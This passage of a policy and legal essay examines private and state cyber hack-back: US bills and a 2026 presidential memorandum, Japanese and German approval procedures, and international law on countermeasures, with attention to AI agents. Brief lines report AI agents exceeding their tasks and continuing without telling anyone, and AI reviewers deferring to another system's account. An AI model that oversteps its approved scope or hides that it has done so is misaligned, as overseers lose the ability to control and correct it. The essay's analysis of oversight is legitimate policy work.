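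Senator Mike Lee introduced a more developed version, the *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act*, in July 2026. It would limit operations to foreign targets that the president has identified and that appear on a public register. Holders of a letter would have to post a bond and keep a log for at least five years, and they could not knowingly act against Americans. The president could pay them bounties from the money they recovered. They would be immune from lawsuits over anything their letter expressly authorised.

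That immunity reverses the 2017 bill's approach, which kept the threat of a lawsuit as a check on careless defenders. The bond would not compensate the clinic in state B, because a company forfeits it for violating the letter, and the bill directs none of the money to bystanders. A payment linked to recovered assets would also give a company a reason to act quickly when it was unsure who owned them.

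### Court orders and disruption units

Large technology companies already act against criminals' systems without breaking into them. They collect evidence, sue the criminals and ask a judge to order that web addresses or servers be handed over or disabled. Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit has done this for more than a decade. In 2013 it worked with the FBI to disrupt a botnet that had stolen more than $500 million from financial institutions. In 2020 it obtained an emergency court order to disable the addresses of command servers for Trickbot, another botnet. Its claims included copyright and trademark infringement.

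Google set up a disruption unit in 2026. Its targets have included IPIDEA, one of the largest networks that route traffic through home internet connections. Google took down dozens of the web domains behind the network with a court's permission, and shared its technical findings with police and other companies.

Under this procedure, someone with no stake in the attack examines the evidence before anyone loses a server. The process can also move fairly fast in an emergency. Its main limits are geographical, since an American judge cannot simply give orders to a hosting company in state B. The hospital could ask that company for help directly. PostQuantum's *The White House Authorized Private Hack-Back* notes that foreign hosts often remove criminal systems voluntarily within hours, because they trust the researchers who ask. A phone call from the hospital to the host might therefore work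 about as quickly as a lawful operation against the server, and the host would know about the clinic.

Takedowns seldom finish off a criminal group. The same article acknowledges that the groups tend to rebuild within weeks.

### What supporters and opponents have right

Supporters of private action start from the government's lack of capacity. According to the findings in the two House bills, the Justice Department prosecuted 153 computer fraud cases in 2015 and 165 in 2017. By the US administration's count, Americans lost more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled fraud in 2025. *Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026) reports the security writer Tom Uren's argument that the FBI can pursue only the most important groups, while the military and intelligence agencies have other priorities.

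Baker argued that companies are well placed to trace intruders, because the best time to do so is while the intruder is connected, and the victim is already watching. Government agencies do not have enough skilled staff to wait inside every large company's network, and few companies or privacy campaigners would want them there. Intruders can also escape punishment, because some foreign governments ignore requests for legal help for years and others warn the suspects. The Cipher Brief's *Cyber Policy Failure Congress Refuses to Address* criticises Congress for failing in forty years to decide whether a victim may interrupt a theft of data in progress.

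These points make a strong case that victims need more help than they get, but a weaker one for hack-back, because wiping a server does not put anyone in prison either. Leonard Bailey, a former federal prosecutor writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, asks how much private operations would achieve against attackers who treat their servers as disposable.

Opponents reply that victims will often hit the wrong machine, because they see only the last computer the attack passed through. Kerr warned that a legal right to hit back would encourage attackers to provoke retaliation against a computer of their choice, a trick he called a "bankshot". They could set two innocent companies against each other.

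The attackers may also hit back. Raghavan and colleagues report that when American authorities disrupted Flax Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, it flooded the FBI and its partners with traffic and gave up only after realising whom it was attacking. Attackers would not back off in the same way on learning that their target was a hospital.

Private operations can interfere with the state's own. An intelligence agency may be watching the server in state B, or the police may need it as evidence. A company that wiped it would ruin either effort without knowing about it. The FBI notice in the 2017 bill would have reduced this risk, but only if someone compared each notice with other agencies' secret operations before acknowledging it. PostQuantum adds that foreign security teams may stop sharing information with American companies if they suspect that it will be used in an attack. Much of the cooperation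 behind successful takedowns depends on their trust.

In *The Perils of Privatized Cyberwarfare*, Deibert (2026) objects to private operations even when the government commissions them. Companies that make money by breaking into systems have a reason to keep software flaws secret, which leaves other users of the software exposed. These companies also attract spies. In 2015, intruders stole the internal records of the Italian spyware company Hacking Team, including details of its government customers. Deibert directs the Citizen Lab, which has spent years exposing abuses by such companies, and he generalises from some of the worst companies. A company like Microsoft has more to lose, but the bills would not have restricted the work to companies of that kind.

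### What companies want, and the debate outside the United States

Most companies do not seem to be asking for permission to hack back. Bailey finds the loudest support among security firms that would sell the service. Most chief executives and boards do not think fighting Russian or Iranian intelligence is part of their business, and they will not accept legal risks that nobody can define. Bailey does see value in closer cooperation with government. Companies have helped with more than 30 joint disruption operations since 2020, but officials still arrange most of this work case by case.

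It is unclear how many companies hack back in secret. eWeek's *U.S. Lawmakers File Bill to Enable Businesses to Pursue Cyber Criminals* reported that the office of Tom Graves, who sponsored the 2017 bill, said skilled defenders were already using illegal techniques. Steptoe's *Taking the Offense to Defend Networks* observes that such claims never include details or come from a company that hacked back. The lack of examples proves little, because people who break the law have good reasons to keep quiet, but it does mean that Congress had almost no evidence about whether the practice worked.

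British discussion has concentrated on how the state might use private-sector skills. In *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (2026), a collection edited by MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, Pia Hüsch and Charles Coventry compare several arrangements, including reserve forces and contractors who work inside government teams. They think a contract backed by a ministerial warrant is the most suitable way to expand offensive operations. The warrant would remove criminal and civil liability under British law for specified acts, and the contract would define the targets and keep officials in control. Letters of marque remain "a no-go" in Britain, partly because they give the government so little control. Hüsch and Coventry found no public example of a warrant authorising a company to carry out a destructive operation, though much of the relevant material is secret.

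Neither a warrant of this kind nor an American letter of marque would protect the company's staff from prosecution in state B.

In Canada, Sandle (2026), in *Canada's cyber defence dilemma*, expects policymakers to face similar questions as AI speeds up both attack and defence.

### When the private actor is an AI agent

AI weakens one of Baker's main arguments. In 2012, few people could break into an attacker's tools, and most of them worked outside government. If an agent can supply much of that skill, a police force can run one as easily as a company can. The shortage would then be of people who can check evidence and make decisions, and private hack-back does not relieve that shortage. The victim would still have the best view of the attack, but could pass what it sees to the authorities within seconds.

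AI agents make Kerr's objections more serious. In 2012 he opposed giving such a power to everyone who "happens to own or control a computer", though few owners then had the skill to use it. The 2017 bill's findings called for "qualified defenders", but that restriction is much weaker when a hospital can rent the skill by the hour. The bankshot also becomes more dangerous. Staff at two companies who mistake each other for attackers may discover the error by telephone, while two agents with advance approval could exchange several rounds of attacks before anyone at either company noticed.

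Mistakes would multiply too. A human team that breaks into ten servers a year and picks the wrong one 1 per cent of the time would hit a bystander about once a decade. An agent with the same error rate that entered 10,000 servers a year would hit about 100 bystanders annually. Many companies might also buy the same agent, and a single flaw could then cause all their copies to attack the wrong servers on the same day.

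Some of the proposed safeguards would be much less useful if an AI agent were doing the hacking back. The hospital's agent could write the notice to the FBI, and an FBI computer could acknowledge it a second later, without anyone at either end reading it. The 2017 bill's rules also depended on what the defender intended, and such rules are hard to apply when software chose the target. A bond would work much as before, and so would a log if the agent could not alter it.

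The owner of the server in state B has not consented to the intrusion, whether a person or an AI agent carries it out. Raghavan and colleagues conclude that the legal risk still depends on whether the action stays inside the defender's own network. Foreign law still applies, and the hospital would still suffer any retaliation.

AI may help most with court orders and requests to hosting companies. An agent could assemble the evidence, identify the host and draft the request within minutes of an attack. A judge, or an employee of the host who can see the clinic's account, would then decide what happens to the server.

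## How the United States, Japan and Germany approve operations

The United States, Japan and Germany have recently gone beyond court orders and requests to hosting companies by writing procedures for entering servers like the one in state B without the owner's consent. In the United States, two federal officials decide whether to approve an operation. In Japan, an independent commission decides. In Germany, a judge decides in some cases and the police alone decide in others.

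### An American operation from proposal to approval

*Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, a memorandum President Trump signed on 12 August 2026, lets vetted American companies break into the systems of foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. The National Coordination Center, which dates from a January 2025 executive order on immigration, manages the programme. Two executive directors oversee it, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security.

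If the hospital is American, it can sign a commercial agreement with a participating company and share what it knows about the attack. The information must come from the hospital's normal business activities, so its own network logs would qualify. The company can then propose an operation to the centre. Federal, state and local agencies can also point companies towards criminal groups. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, a fact sheet on the memorandum, encourages companies to make commercial agreements like the hospital's. A company must disclose all such agreements to the centre.

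The proposal is a standard package that identifies the target and describes the operation. In a check called deconfliction, officials compare it with the plans of other law enforcement agencies, the intelligence agencies and the Departments of State, Treasury and War, so that the company does not disrupt an operation already under way. The Department of Justice separately reviews any proposal that targets an American or raises constitutional or international obligations, and makes sure that any necessary court order is in place.

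The executive directors must then review the package and give the company written approval and direction before it acts. The published memorandum contains no exception for emergencies and no deadline for a decision. It is less clear on whether both directors must agree. Under one passage, each director may approve operations by their own department's personnel after coordinating with the other. Under another, "the Program Executive Directors" approve every package. If the directors disagreed about the server in state B, the hospital's company could not tell from the memorandum whose view would prevail.

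Companies have to show technical skill, a record of successful cyber operations, secure premises and vetted staff, and the centre re-evaluates each company at least once a year. The two departments may also require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks its contract. Forfeiting the bond would badly hurt a small specialist firm but hardly affect a large defence contractor. The memorandum does not set aside any of the money for people the company has harmed.

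### What the American rules exclude

The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. The memorandum calls these results "Critical Outcomes" and does not name anyone else who could approve such an operation. Destroying data is not a Critical Outcome. Wiping the server in state B could well count as likely to cause serious injury if the clinic's doctors need their records to treat patients safely, but the directors would have to know the clinic was there.

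The programme may target only foreign groups that commit cybercrime against Americans or American interests. It excludes any group that is an institutional part of a foreign government or operates wholly under a foreign government's direction. Officials must assume that a group has no such connection unless "clear intelligence" establishes one.

This presumption matters because many groups fall somewhere between criminal and state actors. In *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains that some criminal groups take money or orders from a state, and others work under coercion. North Korean state hackers commit crimes to get round sanctions, while some Chinese state hackers do so in their spare time for personal gain. DiMolfetta (2026), in *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber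 program*, identifies Russia as a particular difficulty for the same reason.

The memorandum rules out action only against groups "wholly" under state direction, so a gang that takes some orders from a government but otherwise works for itself remains a lawful target. CSIS reads the memorandum as forbidding action against any state-associated group, and worries that months of intelligence work on a group's connections could make the company miss its chance to act. But officials do not need to finish that work, because a group is presumed criminal when there is doubt. This presumption saves time but increases the risk that an American contractor will attack people who work for a foreign state.

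The label "no clear intelligence of a state connection" also suits software poorly, because it could mean that analysts looked hard and found nothing or that nobody looked, and an agent given only the label could not tell which. CSIS recommends that the government draw up a list of permitted targets and share the intelligence behind it with companies. That would help, but someone would still have to decide whether a particular server belongs to a listed group.

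### The duty to stop, and who checks afterwards

A company that discovers it has exceeded the limits of an approved operation must stop, limit the consequences and notify the centre immediately. The memorandum's examples all have a US connection: unintentionally targeting a US person, a computer in the United States or a computer that a US person controls. Exceeding the approval in state B would also trigger this duty, but only if the approval was specific enough. If the company was told only to "disrupt the server", it would have no reason to stop when it reached the clinic's files.

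The rule for deaths and injuries is oddly weaker. If a company comes to believe that an approved operation may have a Critical Outcome, the memorandum requires it to notify the centre at once, but does not expressly require it to stop. The operating procedures could add that requirement. An AI agent would need the requirement to stop built in, because it could finish the operation before anyone at the centre read the notification.

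Both duties also begin only when the company notices the problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents often recognised that they had gone beyond their task and carried on without telling anyone. A company using a similar agent would need separate monitoring to learn that it had something to report.

Review after an operation stays largely within the executive branch. Companies report on their activities to the centre, and the directors must report on the programme to two White House officials by 8 February 2027 and every year after that. The published text does not provide for an independent body to examine completed operations, or for anyone to tell a server's owner that the government's contractor has accessed it. It also creates no right that an injured person could enforce in court against the United States. CSIS wants the White House to agree with Congress on which committees will supervise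 the programme, since those responsible for homeland security, justice and intelligence all have a claim.

The national cyber director is one of the report's two recipients. Sean Cairncross, who held that post and oversaw the administration's cyber strategy, is leaving the government, according to *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (Geller, 2026).

### Legal protection that depends on having no discretion

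The memorandum describes the programme as part of lawful "investigatory, protective, or intelligence operations" by federal law enforcement. This wording closely follows an exemption in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Chertoff, 2026) treats the Act as the main legal obstacle to private operations. The exemption covers only lawfully authorised activity, so the government still needs a legal basis for each operation. CSIS notes that offensive cyber operations normally run under military or intelligence authority, and that neither of the two departments in charge has military authority.

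At a webinar described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), Leonard Bailey, the former prosecutor, said that companies in the programme are "buying a lot of risk without much protection". He argued that a presidential memorandum cannot override the Act or the surveillance laws, so the programme creates a new structure but no new legal powers. Companies are protected only while they follow the government's directions and exercise no discretion, and they are not protected in foreign courts. They may even lose some existing powers, because certain laws let service providers protect their own networks, but not as the government's proxy.

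Bailey's condition is especially hard to apply to AI agents, which are useful largely because they choose their own steps. If an official approves "remove the attackers' program from this server" and the agent decides to disable a second program that keeps restoring the first, it is unclear whether the company has followed its directions or used its discretion. A much more detailed approval would be safest for the company, but it takes time to write and requires knowledge of the server that nobody may have before entering it.

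CSIS proposes that Congress give participating companies blanket legal protection and reconsider it after a year. This would make companies easier to recruit, but it would also remove much of the pressure on them to be careful during the programme's first year, when officials would know least about how often operations go wrong. CSIS also suggests beginning with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. This seems safer because a mistaken seizure is usually easier to reverse than a wiped disk.

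The other speakers at the webinar disagreed about whether the programme would achieve much. Jason Kikta of the software company Automox thought it "farcical" to expect companies to identify attackers better than the National Security Agency can. He is probably right about identifying which government backs a group, but less clearly right about identifying which server is sending commands. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology saw a conflict between the programme's aims, because companies are supposed to make operations faster and more numerous, but deconfliction uses up the time they save. AI does little to shorten this delay, which comes from agencies deciding whether they object.

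The range of possible targets is also uncertain. Bailey noted that the memorandum mentions fraud, predatory schemes and cybercrime without clearly limiting which crimes count. Bailey also could not rule out its use to watch foreign groups that try to influence American politics. CSIS expects the memorandum to cover Mexican drug cartels and, because they have a history of violence against their enemies, recommends that the FBI and the Department of Justice prepare to protect companies' employees.

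### What the United States has decided about AI

The memorandum does not mention AI or autonomous agents, but it directs the centre to use automation "to streamline Program elements wherever appropriate", subject to its other requirements. These include review and written approval by the directors, so a system that approved operations by itself would break the rules. Software could still write the company's proposal, compare it with the standard template and search for conflicts with other agencies. The directors might then be signing a package that one AI system had assembled and another had checked. A director who read 100 packages in an eight-hour day would have less than five minutes for each.

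The memorandum does not prohibit a company from using an agent to carry out an operation that the directors have approved. *License to Hack*, a guide to the programme by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that such an agent could exceed the approved limits and cost the company its bond. The company therefore has a financial reason to supervise its agent, but the published rules do not require any particular form of supervision.

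The administration's broader policy favours more autonomy. In *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), published in March, the White House promises to adopt "agentic AI in ways that securely scale network defence and disruption", as Cyber Daily quotes it. "Disruption" presumably includes action outside the government's own networks, but the strategy only states intent and gives no agent permission to enter a server. The memorandum that followed in August still required a written human decision before every operation.

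The details should appear in the operating procedures. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) says these were due by 11 October 2026. Parts of the procedures must follow a classified annex, so the public may never see all of them. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in mid-October the administration was still moving to appoint the programme's leaders and had not settled how it would pay or protect companies.

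### Japan's independent commission

Japan allows only state bodies to carry out active cyber defence operations. Its parliament, the Diet, passed the legislation in May 2025, and the police and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, have been able to carry out operations under it since 1 October 2026. Companies that run essential services report attacks and share information, but the law does not authorise them to enter an attacker's machine.

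In Japan, the police normally act first. Under the amended Police Duties Execution Act, designated officers may act against a computer involved in a cyberattack if leaving it alone would risk serious harm to people's lives, bodies or property and the need is urgent. They can order its administrator to deal with the problem or do so themselves over the network, for instance by deleting the attackers' program. If the computer is abroad, the officers must belong to the National Police Agency, and the foreign minister must be consulted first.

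Japan's prime minister can bring in the Self-Defense Forces against an especially organised and planned attack from abroad on important systems, such as those of the government or essential services. The forces must have skills or information the operation needs, and the National Public Safety Commission, which supervises the police, must request or agree to their help. They then work jointly with the police. The forces can also protect their own computers and those of US forces in Japan.

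In Japan, a separate body, the Cyber Communications Information Supervisory Commission, must approve an operation before the police or the military enters a machine. Both houses of the Diet must consent to the appointment of its chair and four other members. If there is no time to ask, officers may act first and notify the commission afterwards. The commission then examines their actions and can recommend changes. It reports to the Diet each year.

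If the hospital were Japanese, the police would have to persuade people outside their chain of command that the server in state B was dangerous enough to enter. That is a stronger check than the American one, where the programme that approves operations also has an interest in their success. Its weak point is the emergency exception. The faster attacks become, the more often officers can truthfully say they had no time to ask, and an agent that can act within seconds would make waiting for the commission look slow in almost every case. How often officers use the exception will be a better measure of the commission's influence than how many operations it approves.

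The law's rules on entering computers do not mention AI agents. They give the power to designated officers, who could presumably use an agent as a tool but could not transfer their legal responsibility to it. The rules on monitoring communications do require automation. When the government collects internet traffic to look for attacks, software must select technical data, such as network addresses, and discard private messages before an official can see them. This filtering protects people's privacy, but it is a much narrower task than deciding whose server to enter.

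### Germany's new police powers

The Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, passed a cybersecurity law on 12 November 2026 that gives new powers to two federal police forces and to the BSI, the national cybersecurity agency. Interior minister Alexander Dobrindt had described the law as flipping a switch from investigating attacks to stopping them (Dobrindt 2026, *Rede des Bundesministers des Innern, Alexander Dobrindt, zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit*).

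Germany's federal government sent its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (Bundesregierung, 2026) to the Bundestag in June, and members could still amend the bill before the vote. It would give the BSI wider powers to order service providers to redirect harmful traffic. It leaves breaking into computers to the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and the Federal Police, who guard borders, railways and airports. An attack on a hospital would probably fall to the BKA, but the approval procedure is easiest to follow in the bill's section on the Federal Police, so the example used here is an attack on a railway company by the same server in state B.

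Under the bill, the Federal Police could forbid the use of a computer that is the source of the danger, or redirect and block its traffic. They could also secretly enter it to read, delete or change data connected with the attack, including the malicious software, its control files and logs, and any stolen data. Officers would have to limit themselves to this data as far as technically possible, and undo their changes at the end unless that would defeat the purpose of the operation. The bill would allow operations to affect third parties if this is unavoidable.

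Only some of these intrusions need a court order. If officers enter a "private" computer without consent in a way that lets them collect data, the danger must be urgent and concern something important, such as a person's life, an essential public service or the computers of many people. A senior Federal Police official must apply to the local court, which decides without hearing the computer's owner. If there is no time, the same senior officials can issue the order themselves, but they must then go to the court without delay, and the order lapses after three days unless the court confirms it.

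The three-day limit works well for an operation that lasts a week, but much less well when an agent deletes a program in two seconds, because the deletion is finished before the court can refuse it. Even so, the emergency procedure requires a human decision before the intrusion, made by a senior official instead of a judge.

A computer counts as "private" only if somebody uses it privately as their own and it can hold enough data to reveal important parts of that person's life. A hijacked family laptop would qualify. The server in state B probably would not, because it belongs to a business, so the police might be able to enter it without a judge even though it holds many people's medical records. For measures outside the court procedure, the section does not specify how senior the deciding officer must be. An agent would also need to know whether the computer it was about to enter was private,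 which a network address often does not show.

Where a court order is required, its terms are closer to instructions that software could follow than anything in the American memorandum. The order must be in writing, identify the connection or device, and describe the measure's kind, extent and end time. An agent could check these limits before every step. If the attackers moved to another machine, the agent would need a new order to follow them.

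The bill adds the computer's owner to the people the Federal Police must normally notify after a secret measure. Notification can come much later, and the police may forbid service providers to reveal an operation for up to 12 months after it ends. To extend the ban beyond that, they need a court's agreement. But an owner who learns of an intrusion can challenge it, which the clinic could hardly do under the American programme.

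The bill's section on the Federal Police does not mention AI, autonomous action or servers abroad, but the bill does regulate automatic processing elsewhere. When the BSI stores data from the federal government's own networks to look for attacks, it must normally use software to analyse the data, and people need additional grounds to access it. Germany thus shares Japan's view that software can be less intrusive than a human reader, but neither country has applied that reasoning to breaking into computers.

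### Objections in Germany and the intelligence reform

A Left party motion in the Bundestag called for the government to drop hack-back legislation. It objected that only 5 per cent of the bill's annual cost of nearly €60 million was for the BSI, with most of the rest going to the police. The bill's own estimates support that figure, and include 264 new posts at the BKA, 90 at the Federal Police and 21 at the BSI. Since the BSI does most of the work of helping organisations secure their own networks, the motion's criticism of the spending priorities is reasonable, but it does not show that the police powers would fail.

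Bitkom, Germany's technology industry association, was more open to new powers. Its *Maßvolle Einführung von aktiver Cyberabwehr* (2026) asked for clear limits, orders from a judge and no hack-backs. The Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, asked whether the total burden on companies was reasonable, in an opinion that the Bundesregierung (2026) forwarded to parliament in July.

Active cyber defence also raises constitutional doubts in Germany. The constitution leaves most policing to the states, so the federal government needs a specific constitutional basis for a general power to avert cyberattacks. A paper by the research service of the Bundestag (2026) cites a 2020 article arguing that the constitution needed reform before federal agencies took on active cyber defence. In November 2026 Simone Ruf, a German civil liberties lawyer, published further constitutional objections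 in Just Security.

The bill requires a judge's approval for operations on private computers but not on office computers, and this distinction could also be challenged in court. The bill's definition of a private computer borrows much of its wording from a 2008 judgment in which the Federal Constitutional Court recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems. But the court observed in the same judgment that the business use of a computer can also reveal a great deal about a person.

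On 13 November, a day after the cybersecurity law, the Bundestag passed a separate reform of the intelligence services. The Federal Police's rules on court orders, time limits and notifying owners apply only to that force, so they do not show how a German intelligence service would get approval for an operation. Before either law can take effect, the Bundesrat must consider it and the federal president must sign it. It then takes effect on the date it specifies, or on the fourteenth day after publication if it specifies none.

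## What international law allows a state to do in response

State A can authorise an operation on the server under its own law, but it cannot waive state B's rights. The operation may still breach an obligation that state A owes state B under international law. State A needs state B's consent, or one of the few justifications that international law recognises, only if the operation would otherwise breach such an obligation.

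Lawyers usually start from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, which contains 154 rules and nearly 600 pages of commentary. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021) points out that the manual mentions autonomous software when defining technical terms but does not examine its legal implications. A small group of scholars has since taken up that question.

### Whether entering a server breaches sovereignty

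Sovereignty is a state's supreme authority within its territory, including over the computers there. Under Rule 4 of the Manual, a state must not conduct cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. Britain rejects this rule. In 2018 its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, accepted that sovereignty is a fundamental principle but denied that it creates a ban on cyber operations beyond the ban on intervention. On the British view, state A would need no legal justification to enter the server and delete the attackers' program, as long as it neither coerced state B nor used force.

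Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, found no other state that had publicly shared Britain's view that sovereignty is not a rule a cyber operation can break. Schmitt directed the Tallinn Manual project, so he is hardly a neutral judge of it, but the published positions support his finding. Austria, the Czech Republic, Finland, France, Germany, Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Switzerland all treat sovereignty as such a rule. NATO's 2020 doctrine does too, with a British reservation. A 2017 Pentagon memorandum leaned towards the British view, but the United States has since moved away from it.

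The states that accept the rule disagree about how serious an operation's effects must be to violate it. France and Iran appear to treat any unauthorised penetration of their systems as a violation, while New Zealand does not. Nearly everyone agrees that physical damage is enough. According to Schmitt, the prevailing view is that permanently disabling a system or forcing its owner to replace parts is also a violation. There is no consensus on operations with lesser effects.

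Haataja concluded that few states would object if a defensive program only traced an attack to its source and gathered intelligence there, and named France and Iran as the exceptions. That count is now out of date because in 2024 the African Union, which has 55 members, adopted a common position that any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure in another state is unlawful. If state B belongs to the African Union, it could object to an agent that copied the decryption keys, even if the agent left every file intact.

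An operation can also violate sovereignty by usurping a function that belongs to the other state's government, even if it damages nothing. Schmitt's example is a police program that activates when it detects criminal activity, then enters the criminals' system abroad to disable it or collect evidence. Without consent, this usurps the other state's power to enforce the law on its own territory. Most scholars consider peacetime espionage lawful, however. An agent that copied the keys for a police force would therefore act unlawfully, though it might act lawfully if it did so for an intelligence service.

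This is awkward for the American, Japanese and German procedures, because all rely on law enforcement. Japanese and German officers would still be using police powers on state B's territory, even though they would be averting a danger rather than gathering evidence for a trial.

The ban on intervention is narrower. It covers only coercion over matters that a state is free to decide for itself, such as its elections or foreign policy. Schmitt thinks active defence will rarely breach it, because state B is not free to attack hospitals abroad. Intervention also requires an intention to coerce, whereas a state can violate sovereignty by accident. If an agent sent to copy the keys crashed the server, state A would not have intervened in state B's affairs, but it might well have violated state B's sovereignty. The British position therefore removes the rule most likely to cover an agent's mistakes.

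It also gives Britain fewer wrongs to respond to. Schmitt concludes that a state that attacked another country's only international port with ransomware would not be intervening if its aim were simply to get money. Britain has tried to bring more harmful cyber operations within the ban on intervention. In a 2022 speech, Suella Braverman, then attorney general, said that a foreign state would breach the ban if it coercively prevented the provision of essential medical services.

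### Countermeasures, one condition at a time

A countermeasure lets an injured state break an obligation to the state that wronged it. Suppose first that state B's intelligence service encrypted the hospital's files, and state A wants its AI agent to enter and disable the service's server.

Rule 20 of the Manual requires a prior wrongful act, so state B must have breached an obligation it owed to state A. Disabling a hospital probably qualifies, while reading its files probably does not. The agent would have to distinguish an attack from espionage, but the two can look alike in the first hours because attackers usually explore a network before they damage it.

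The act must also be attributable to a state. A state is responsible for its own agencies and for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, but not for criminals working alone, so ordinary ransomware attacks do not qualify. The American programme can seldom rely on countermeasures because its officials must presume that a criminal group has no government connection.

According to Schmitt, a countermeasure may still be available if state B failed in a duty to stop attacks from its territory, because the wrongful act would then be state B's inaction. An agent can detect that the server is still running, but not whether anyone in state B's government knows about it or has tried to shut it down.

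State A bears the risk of being wrong. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codified the law of state responsibility, holds that a state taking countermeasures "acts at its peril". Most of the Manual's experts agreed, while a minority would excuse an honest and reasonable mistake. Schmitt supports the majority because reparations are due only for a wrongful act, so excusing the mistake would leave the victim without them. Schmitt adds that the less control a state keeps over an operation, the more reasonable it is to make it bear the risk. Good test results would therefore not protect state A if its agent chose the wrong target.

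Under Rule 21, a countermeasure must aim to make state B stop or repair the harm, not to punish it. State A may target government or private systems in state B that had nothing to do with the attack, but it must end the countermeasure once state B complies. An agent needs some way to learn that state B has complied, because the first sign may be a message between foreign ministries rather than a change in network traffic.

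Rule 22 prohibits force and violations of fundamental human rights. A minority of the experts would allow limited force in response to force that falls short of an armed attack. On the majority view, state A could not wreck the server's hardware in a way that amounts to force, and it could not shut down a hospital in state B in retaliation for the shutdown of its own.

Rule 23 requires a response to be proportionate, meaning commensurate with the injury. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, explains the standard through two older disputes. In the first, France refused to let an American airline switch to a smaller plane in London on its route from San Francisco to Paris, and the United States threatened to stop Air France's flights from Paris to Los Angeles. In 1978 a tribunal found this not "clearly disproportionate" and observed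 that such comparisons can only be approximate. In the second, Hungary abandoned a joint dam project and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the Danube. The International Court of Justice held the diversion disproportionate, partly because of its continuing effects on the environment.

Margulies infers that an injured state deserves some deference, which lawyers call a margin of appreciation. If its response had to match the injury exactly, the state would do too little for fear of doing too much, and the response might achieve nothing. On this view, shutting down the intelligence service's server for a few days would be an acceptable answer to the attack on the hospital. Cutting off a city's electricity would not, because it would harm a far more important interest than the one state B had injured.

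Margulies would give this deference only to states that map an adversary's networks in advance, check an agent's conclusions with other systems, help repair accidental damage and regularly review how their agents perform. Margulies accepts that part of the proposal goes beyond existing law. Margulies cites the Boeing 737 Max as a warning against relying on a single source, because readings from one sensor set off the dives that led to two crashes. The point is sound, but a second system is a weak check if it relies on the first one's account, as METR's AI reviewers showed.

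Advance mapping is harder to defend. Margulies argues that states have a duty to spy where feasible, and gives the example of autonomous malware that a state plants in a rival's network so that it can respond to an attack. France and the African Union's members would probably regard planting it as unlawful. On that view, state A would have acted unlawfully against state B before the hospital was attacked.

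A countermeasure should also be reversible where possible. Flooding a server with traffic usually meets this condition, because the server recovers when the traffic stops, while wiping a disk may not. Margulies notes, however, that a flood has no built-in time limit and that some of its effects are permanent, as when investors miss a trade because a financial network was down. The Manual's experts disagreed about whether a state must choose the option that is easiest to reverse or may choose any reversible one. Still, this condition is easier than most to turn into instructions for software. An agent can copy data before changing it, and its operators can deny it access to the command that wipes a disk.

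### The dispute over notice

Under the International Law Commission's articles, state A must first call on state B to meet its obligations. It must then announce its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. The articles make an exception for urgent countermeasures that a state needs to preserve its rights.

France, the Netherlands and the United States oppose a strict duty to give notice before responding when a warning would let the other side prepare. Britain adds that notice could reveal secret capabilities. Schmitt concludes that an absolute duty would prohibit automatic responses, although a state could still use an agent after giving notice. If the exception for urgency applies, an automatic response may be lawful, provided the state can convincingly justify acting without warning.

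In *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, a paper for the CCDCOE, Stroppa reads the exception more narrowly: urgency excuses state A from announcing its response and offering to negotiate, but not from demanding that state B stop. Some scholars doubt that the duty to make this demand exists. Software could formally satisfy it by sending the demand automatically and disabling the server two seconds later, but state B would have no real chance to comply.

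A state also has to judge urgency case by case. It would not be doing so if it followed a standing rule that treats every ransomware attack as urgent. The eleven-hour gap before the agents could run commands on Hugging Face's servers would have left ample time to send a demand and wait for an answer.

### Hijacked servers, private firms and allies

Rule 25, on third parties, causes the greatest difficulty for active defence. A countermeasure excuses breaches only of obligations owed to the state responsible for the attack. Suppose the intelligence service of a third country, state C, attacked the hospital through the hijacked server in state B. State A may take countermeasures against state C, but entering the server could violate the sovereignty of state B, which did nothing wrong. Attackers often work through other people's machines, so countermeasures will often not cover the server that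 a defender most wants to reach.

If state B was responsible for the attack, Rule 25 does not protect the clinic, because the clinic is in state B. The clinic would have to rely on proportionality and human rights for protection.

Under Rule 24, only an injured state may take countermeasures, so private firms may not take them on their own behalf. Countermeasures enforce obligations between states, and state B owes its duty to respect sovereignty to state A, not to the hospital. The hospital can give its evidence to its government and ask it to act. If the hospital hacks back by itself and prosecutors in state B charge its staff, they have no defence under this body of law. If the government instructs a company to act, the operation counts as the government's, and the government must justify it.

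States disagree about whether an ally may take countermeasures for the injured state, a question that matters a great deal to small countries without advanced cyber forces. In 2019, Estonia's then president, Kersti Kaljulaid, argued that states may support a directly injured state in this way. France rejected the idea the same year. New Zealand was open to it in limited circumstances in 2020, while Canada found too little state practice in 2022 to conclude that the law permits it. AI agents might make the dispute less important, because an ally could give the software to the injured state, whose own officials would run it, and the injured state would then be taking the countermeasure itself.

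### Self-defence

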